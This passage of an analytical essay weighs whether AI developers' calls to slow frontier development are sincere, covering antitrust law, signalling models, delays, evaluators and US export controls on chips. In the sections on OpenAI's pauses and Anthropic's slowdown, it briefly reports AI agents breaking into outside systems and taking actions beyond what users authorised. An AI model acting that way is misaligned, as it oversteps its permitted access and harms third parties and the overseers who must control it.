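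The comparison with California is a little misleading, because California uses these figures to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess, whereas the draft uses them to decide when the government may stop a model. A high threshold is more harmful in the draft, because an official may have to wait until a disaster is close before acting.

A company that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to write a bill like Anthropic's leaked draft, because any developer could afford the evaluators and the government would have trouble stopping any model. The draft looks more like an attempt at what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules softened. Bores pointed out that Anthropic, in its June framework, accepted overriding state laws only if the federal law at least matched the framework's strongest measures. The draft fell short of that, according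 to comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Anthropic also had a motive unrelated to competitors. In June the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reported. Bullock noted that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he dislikes. In any case, the draft hasn't changed the law, so it is at most an attempt.

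### The five principles of 30 November

Six weeks later the company's position looked quite different. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law and described steps that Anthropic had already taken on its own. The table compares the principles with the draft bill, using the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

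| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce, without a licence | Government agencies or evaluators the government approves, plus independent evaluators inside each company |
| Stopping a model | A judge must find an imminent risk | The authorities can stop release, training or internal use when the risk is unacceptable |
| AI that improves AI | No speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor |
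| Capability | No safety standards that rise with capability | Stricter safety and security standards for more capable models |
| State laws | Overrides several kinds | States may go further in most areas |

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei also wrote that obeying AI regulation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. He rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

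The waiting period would mostly burden the leaders. It would delay Anthropic's use of its best model for research by two or three months, and by Raschka's measure the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed frontier in early December. Followers whose models fell below the threshold would not be delayed, so the rule would be a poor way for a leading company to hold back cheaper competitors.

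The standards for more capable models could have the opposite effect. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model, so an open-weight developer may be unable to meet a standard that requires lasting safeguards. At a high enough level of capability, such a standard would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Amodei's promise to leave room for open-weight models doesn't settle which safeguards would count for them. As with the duty to recall a model, the safety and commercial cases for the standard rest on the same fact, in this case that a published model's safeguards can be removed.

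### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman argued that developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards, and that shared standards would protect cautious laboratories from falling behind.

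Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Without these details, nobody can work out how much the proposal would burden OpenAI or its competitors.

OpenAI did suggest a way to measure capability, called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

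(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. If its developer split each word into two pieces, the same prediction would score about 2.8, the square root of 8, because perplexity would be averaged over twice as many pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A legal limit on perplexity would need one method for all developers, because each would otherwise have a reason to choose a method that made its model look less capable.

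Critics' suspicion of Anthropic applies here too. Anthropic had the best public model in November, so OpenAI might have gained from a cap that stopped the leader first. But both companies may have stronger private models, and OpenAI's could be ahead.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American competition law forbids most agreements between competitors to restrict what they supply. In the earlier example, two firms each made 30 units, sold them at 40 and earned 900. If they agreed to make 22.5 each, buyers would get a quarter less, the price would rise to 55, and each firm would earn 1,012.50. Developers who agree to delay better models also restrict supply, whatever their reasons.

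Safety is a poor defence in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. Agreements about the pace of technology can also make the public less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

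Competitors may legally join together to ask the government for a rule. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws against heavy trucks, partly through groups that appeared independent. The Supreme Court held that competition law doesn't forbid such lobbying, even when its purpose is to destroy a competitor. AI developers can therefore campaign jointly for a law that slows them all, but they take a serious legal risk if they privately agree on the same slowdown. A law would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei called regulation the most effective way to pace the industry.

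Amodei also asked for a "narrow waiver" from competition law for some conversations about safety. Supporters think this would remove an obstacle to cooperation. An article in Just Security argues that fear of antitrust lawsuits is a central reason developers don't work together to address security risks or to make sure they take enough time to vet new models.

Congress already had a bill on a related problem, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. Its stated purpose is to settle how competition law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, the sponsors presented it mainly as a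 defence against Chinese espionage and distillation, in which a company copies a model by training another on its answers. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, also mentions other frontier AI risks to national security.

PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, describes the exemption as a defence a company could raise after being sued. The company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the conduct, and the bill wouldn't protect price-fixing, the division of markets or similar violations. If this summary is right, developers could safely tell each other how an attacker got past their safeguards. An agreement to release models more slowly would be much harder to defend, since it resembles the agreements the bill leaves illegal.

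The bill also came seven weeks before Amodei's first essay on pacing, so it can't have been a response to that essay. By mid-September, senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worried that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers.

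### The charge of a cartel

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that AI companies lose money because each must keep spending on training to match the others, and that pacing development would let them all spend less without fear of falling behind. It compares Amodei's plan to the nineteenth-century railroad cartels, which wanted the law to make railroads publish their rates so that no member could secretly undercut the rest. Evaluators inside every AI company would similarly catch any developer that broke the agreement.

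In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts longer when firms can quickly see each other's progress. The same is true of a cartel, so the monitoring that makes a safety agreement credible can't show that safety is its purpose. The financial motive seems to fit OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest completed quarter as of August.

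A cartel also has trouble raising prices if cheap competitors stay outside it. Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so customers could move to smaller developers or open-weight models if the leaders slowed down. The American Conservative answers that an understanding with China would remove many of these competitors too. A pact that covered Chinese developers would deserve more suspicion for this reason, but it would also do more to reduce a shared danger.

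Congress could write an antitrust waiver that helps developers cooperate on safety but is of little use to a cartel. It could cover test results and security failures, exclude prices and customers, and require a government official to attend the meetings. A developer that wanted only safety would lose little from these limits.

### Who pays the evaluators

The magazine also claimed that Amodei's preferred evaluators have ties to his family. It said METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister.

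METR says it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits. It has named the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme of the conference organiser TED, as its largest source of funding. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, before he joined Anthropic, so a grant from Open Philanthropy would be an indirect tie at most. The marriage is a personal connection, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic pays METR. The magazine also put Anthropic's contract with Accenture, a consulting firm, at $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, this example would matter more, because Accenture would have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

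Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a better objection, which doesn't depend on family ties. He argues that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that without government enforcement the company can ignore them anyway. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Amodei's November principles partly answer this objection, since under them the law would require evaluators, and regulators would have power over the models.

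Competitors have another reason to care about an evaluator's independence. An evaluator with an employee's access to several companies would learn all of their research plans, and the evaluator's friendships at one company could become a commercial problem for the others.

### What the critics want instead

Critics who favour free markets object to giving the government this power at all. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues that only rich companies can afford independent testing and complex compliance work. He compares Amodei's plans to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. His example of a ten-person start-up is weak, because such a company would fall far below Anthropic's proposed thresholds. The objection is stronger for medium-sized and open-weight developers, because an agency could block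 their releases while the largest companies' lobbyists were influencing it.

When Sacks made a similar argument, Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied that more than 3,000 restaurants still compete in San Francisco despite plenty of regulation. But inspectors understand restaurant meals far better than frontier models, which none of them yet knows how to certify as safe. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge of capture, arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the debate about AI is public. Anthropic's draft bill doesn't fit this argument, since it circulated privately until someone leaked it.

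Writers who worry about corporate power want regulation, but don't want AI companies to design it. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks Anthropic asks only for rules that give it an advantage, such as requirements for testing and auditing that it already does. If Anthropic has already paid for this work, a law requiring it would raise only its competitors' costs. The advantage may be small, because evaluators are mostly a fixed cost, and imposing a fixed cost on rivals helps a company only if it drives one of them out of the market. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could use its existing powers more aggressively. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation that doesn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies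 isn't a complete solution, and he supports ordinary liability suits, which would leave courts free to act.

Many safety advocates have the opposite complaint from Sacks. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are so short that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators can't judge models case by case because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do. They fear a kind of regulatory capture in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Amodei replies that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely if they slow down enough.

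Bullock liked the November essay but no longer trusted Anthropic, the company behind it. Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, he wrote, and that bill contained almost none of what Amodei was now recommending. He suggested that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic's support for such a bill would answer Bullock's criticism, but Sacks could still call it a way to hurt competitors. That would be harder to argue if the bill put strict duties on Anthropic and left open-weight developers free to publish.

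## What AI developers have done at their own expense

Amodei has promised to push for a strict law, but he gives up little by promising this while Congress has no such law to vote on. Delaying a model costs a developer money whatever Congress does, so a delay may be better evidence of why the developer warns about danger. That evidence is stronger if a developer that only wanted to slow its rivals would not have delayed the model.

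### Warnings and sacrifices

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an interested party can convey when claims have no direct consequences for the speaker and the listener knows the speaker's interest. Suppose the danger of a new AI model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only its developer knows the value. A regulator wants the strictness of its rule to equal the danger. The developer wants the rule 0.1 stricter, because a strict rule also hurts rivals.

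If the regulator believed the developer's reports, a developer that wanted rules 0.1 stricter than the regulator does would add 0.1 to the true level of danger. The regulator would learn to subtract it, the developer would add more, and precise figures would soon mean nothing. At best, the developer can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator then sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. A developer that wants rules at least 0.25 stricter than the regulator does can't credibly say anything, even when the danger is real. The same is true of a developer that wants much laxer rules and denies the danger.

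*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an expensive action can be convincing when talk isn't. Suppose able workers produce 2 and others produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to people with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, able workers will get the education, because they keep 1.25 after paying for it. Other workers won't, because they would keep only 0.5 and can earn 1 without it. In this example, education identifies the able workers because it costs them less, even if it teaches them nothing.

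A delay costs sincere and strategic developers roughly the same revenue, so it helps tell them apart only if they value the result differently. A sincere developer gets a lower risk of disaster, but a strategic one may get a better chance of a law that hurts its rivals. If that law is worth $20 billion to the strategic developer, and a delay makes it 10 percentage points more likely to pass, the developer will accept any delay that costs less than $2 billion.

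Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They distinguished four kinds of costly signal. A developer can tie its hands with a public promise that would be costly to break, pay a cost it will never recover, commit to a series of payments, or spend money up front that it may later earn back. They praised Anthropic for holding back its Claude chatbot until another company had released something similar. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

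### How much a delay should change one's mind

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere, and so to warn because it fears the danger, or strategic, and so to warn mainly to slow its rivals. Call the initial chance of sincerity p. If a sincere developer would take some action with probability s and a strategic one with probability t, then after seeing the action the chance of sincerity is

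ps / (ps + (1 − p)t).

If a developer has a 50% chance of being sincere, and sincere and strategic developers issue warnings equally often, a warning leaves that chance at 50%. If 80% of sincere developers and 20% of strategic ones would accept a particular delay, seeing the developer accept it raises the chance to 80%.

That assumes nothing else could have caused the delay. Now suppose another problem, such as a security failure, might have forced any developer to wait.

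| Chance that another cause forces a delay | Sincere developers that delay | Strategic developers that delay | Chance of sincerity after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 85% | 40% | 68% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 95% | 80% | 54% |

Two independent delays of the kind in the top row would raise the chance from 50% to 94%, but a second announcement about the same delay should add nothing. The 80% and 20% are made up, and a real developer can both fear the danger and want to slow its rivals. The example is useful mainly because it shows what to ask about each case, which is whether a strategic developer would have done the same thing anyway.

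### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates to 28 September and attributes to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

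These steps cost OpenAI whatever it would have earned from the new model that autumn. But they followed security failures, including the attack on Hugging Face, so they belong near the bottom of the table. A developer whose agents have broken into another company has to find out how, whatever it thinks about the long-term danger of AI, and any sensible company would want the monitoring tools OpenAI then introduced. Fortune (2026) reported that these tools alert OpenAI's security staff within 30 minutes and automatically pause a model if the staff can't resolve the problem in that time.

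Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence of caution, because OpenAI could have tried to sell it with restrictions. Still, a model that goes beyond what its user has authorised is also a bad product. The decision didn't slow any rival and probably helped some.

### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic's record is longer and more mixed. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that in February 2025 the company's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release for nearly a week of tests, although he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion and competitors were about to release their own models. The tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared. The delay was a small sacrifice, but no incident had forced Anthropic to make it.

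Since mid-2025 Anthropic has also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reported Amodei's estimate that they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Anthropic's gross margin was about 40%, so roughly 60 cents of each dollar of revenue went on serving customers. If classifiers made up 5% of that spending for every model, they would cost about 3 cents per dollar of revenue.

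Anthropic's spending on filters is the kind of repeated payment that Imbrie and colleagues describe, and it has continued without a public disaster to explain it. The expense is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic fears biological attacks. But Karpf's objection to testing rules also applies to filters, because a law requiring them would mostly impose costs on competitors that don't run them yet.

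Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in 2026, when it held back Mythos, its most capable model, from February to June. Amodei said in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In the leader-follower example, a leader that stands still while its follower advances loses heavily, so the delay would be an odd choice for a company that mainly wanted to stay ahead. Anthropic said that Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. But attacks by its customers would have damaged the company as well as the victims, so a developer acting strategically would also have had some reason to wait.

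Anthropic slowed down again in the summer. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also suspended some tests and riskier training after finding that its models had broken into outside systems. Fortune reports that the staff moves began in April, three months before the company disclosed those break-ins, so they can't simply have been a response to the bad publicity, although the training pause could have been.

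### Six weeks and fourteen days

In the autumn Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay would last at least six weeks and was "primarily" meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused it. If that is right, the delay belongs higher in the table than OpenAI's pauses.

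The cost of a six-week delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks later would cost about $780 million in sales. Anthropic might make up some of the time later. The delay would hurt Anthropic's competitive position more, since it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

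Anthropic's six-week pause is also hard to verify. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such a serious deception that an employee would probably expose it. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, is somewhat better evidence, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. As Tech Trenches notes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

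The prospectus gave a narrower reason for the delay, which was to protect Anthropic's model weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Theft would be dangerous if the thief misused the model, but the weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, and any company would pay to protect them. The work on alignment, which Amodei added in November, is harder to explain as protecting property.

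On 30 November Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every four months, its capability researchers would be without the newest one about 12% of the time, and could use the previous one during the wait.

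A critic can fairly say that Anthropic accepts only 14 days on its own while wanting its rivals to accept 60 to 90. But the law would bind Anthropic too, and in Gan's model a sincere developer accepts a long delay if its rivals share it and only a short one on its own. The gap is therefore consistent with either sincerity or an attempt to slow rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has also not said that anyone outside the company will check the 14 days, although Tech Trenches points out that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research.

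Reassigning staff may be a greater sacrifice. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, including some of its most senior capability researchers. Faking these transfers would also be harder than starting a training run in secret, because employees would know whether they had changed jobs.

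### Letting evaluators in

In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. OpenAI made a similar commitment. Such access makes it harder to race in secret, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so granting it is some evidence of sincerity.

METR, the first group to examine Anthropic in this way, studied the company between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for about 80% of the increase. This was an awkward result for a company calling for a slowdown. At double speed, Anthropic would make 24 months' worth of its earlier progress in a year. A six-week delay won't stop all of its work, but even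 if it did, the company would still make about 21 months' worth in that year.

Anthropic allowed METR to publish the awkward result but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. That reason is understandable, but the companies have made only part of the sacrifice they promised.

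*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) objects, much as Karpf does, that outside evaluators can't stop anything. It suggests that a developer name the person who can halt a model, publish how often people have challenged its decisions, and show that someone has used or tested the power to halt a model. A company could do all this without slowing down or revealing how its models work, and the published record would make its future claims of restraint easier to check.

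### Promises that Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to release a model that was too dangerous until adequate safeguards were in place. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements at each higher level. In CSET's terms, Anthropic was tying its own hands, although it kept the power to rewrite the policy.

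Anthropic first used its power to change its own safety policy on a fairly minor promise. Its 2023 policy said it would define level 4 before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without the detailed warning signs for level 4 that it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. It had disclosed the change only in a marked-up document linked from its website.

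In February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's central promise, which was to pause whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3 instead introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

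Kaplan's argument is consistent with the race models, in which one developer's restraint achieves little. But Anthropic had the same rivals in mind when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. A sincere developer might drop the promise because it no longer expected a lone pause to help, but a strategic developer might also drop it to keep earning. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of motive, but it is a good reason to give Anthropic's next promise less weight than money it has already spent.

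Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the new policy among conduct that he thinks contradicts Anthropic's warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces his list, which also includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that does AI research, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses internally. Amodei answered with his own list, including the biological filters, the delay of Mythos and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The gift is a poor test of whether his warnings are sincere, because a company can be generous and still want to slow its rivals.

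### Everyone kept releasing models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for pacing. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although only vetted organisations could use Mythos. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC.

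By the end of November Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. The pause reduces sales but needn't slow research, because the company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic said it had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, which is a more convincing sacrifice because it could slow research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays".

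Sacks argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic, but someone who sincerely believes this could still decide to stay. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building it first, staying in the race raises the overall chance from 60% to about 67%. This calculation leaves out any extra haste that Anthropic's presence causes among its rivals, which could cancel the gain. It also relies on Anthropic's opinion that it is more careful than its rivals. As Lawfare observes, each developer may think this of itself and conclude that it should keep going.

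### Other reasons to slow down

Official investigations gave developers another reason to be cautious, because a company under investigation wants to look careful whatever it believes. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Lawsuits are a similar threat. Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These pressures could help explain the pauses of autumn 2026, but not the week of tests in February 2025.

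Computing shortages could make a delay cheaper than it looks. A developer without enough chips for both customers and a huge training run might postpone the run and earn more money in the meantime. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, much of it whether or not it uses the capacity. A delay that left those chips idle would be a real sacrifice, but if Anthropic used them to serve customers, the added revenue might have covered its cost at first. No public figures show which happened. Anthropic has not named a shortage as a reason, though Amodei's word "primarily" does not rule one out.

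Anthropic also had a reputation to protect before it sold shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a listing, and its shares began trading on 19 November. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the delay among the risks and warned that pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors, whereas a company that wanted to impress investors might have advertised its caution. Amodei's essay came 11 days after the listing, too late to raise the price Anthropic got for its shares, though it could still have helped employees and other owners who kept theirs.

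Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 always came close to a product launch or a financial event. But Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that most dates were close to one. Between 1 September and 30 November, it released models on two dates, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Of those 91 days, 70 were within 11 days of one of these events.

### The share price on 30 November

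Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is only weak evidence that restraint is profitable or that investors expected Amodei's proposed law to hold back competitors.

Investors had known about the delay in pretraining since October, so the shares should already have reflected it. The essay's new proposals and voluntary steps could have moved the price, but MSCI was also adding Anthropic to some of its share indexes at the close of trading that day, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Early in the day, after news of the essay, the price was $98.85, so more than half of the rise came later. That fits buying by index funds, though investors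 may also have needed time to digest a long essay.

The shares were swinging widely anyway. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, then rose 24% to $91.88 before the essay appeared. On 3 December they gained another 8.3%, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). The rise on 30 November added roughly $260 billion to Anthropic's value, more than 300 times the $780 million in lost sales from the earlier example. Even if investors had subtracted the full cost of the delay that day, the effect would not have been visible in the price.

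## Safety arguments between the United States and China

Amodei rejected a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and the last of his three steps was to reach an understanding with their governments. Pacing therefore depends partly on whether American and Chinese officials believe each other's warnings. They have reason to doubt them, because the United States has tried since 2022 to slow China's AI industry by restricting its supply of chips, and American officials have been fairly open about it.

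### The stated reasons for export controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS (2022) cited China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and its human rights abuses. In the announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, officials described the chips as "used in military applications". When BIS tightened the rules a year later, it again stressed "military advantage".

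Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, gave a reason broader than the military one. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". A government with that goal has a reason to keep chips from every Chinese company, even after China's army can't get the chips it needs.

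The December 2024 rules were closer to Sullivan's aim. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described them in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

Safety in the developers' sense, meaning accidents, misuse and loss of control, barely appears among these reasons. The closest case was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was designed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving American chips and models to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations". China could not gain access by accepting them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that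 it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 BIS went back to something like the sliding scale. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let Nvidia apply to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but no longer Nvidia's best. The rule caps total processing performance at 21,000. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800 and the newer B200 about 36,000, so the B200 stays off limits.

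An exporter selling the chips to China has to show that the sale won't delay American orders and that China will get at most half as many of the chips as American customers do, and it has to rule out military use. It doesn't have to show that the buyer tests its AI models for dangerous behaviour, which a government mainly afraid of an accident in a Chinese laboratory could easily have required. The stated aim was to maintain America's "technological superiority".

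### The rule on rented chips

In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But data centres in countries such as Malaysia could still buy Nvidia chips themselves and rent Chinese companies time on them.

A US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned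 companies more than 12 million units of processing performance. Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Data centres that already rent out more than the 12 million units have 90 days to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers.

Twelve million units is about 760 H100s, or 330 B200s. A company limited to 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run that reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. So the rule doesn't affect small customers, but it covers anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model. *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026) likewise describes it as a step to stop China training its best models on American chips. The rule also exempts some commercial uses, such as social media. A government afraid of dangerous AI might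 have set these limits, as might one that only wanted to stay ahead.

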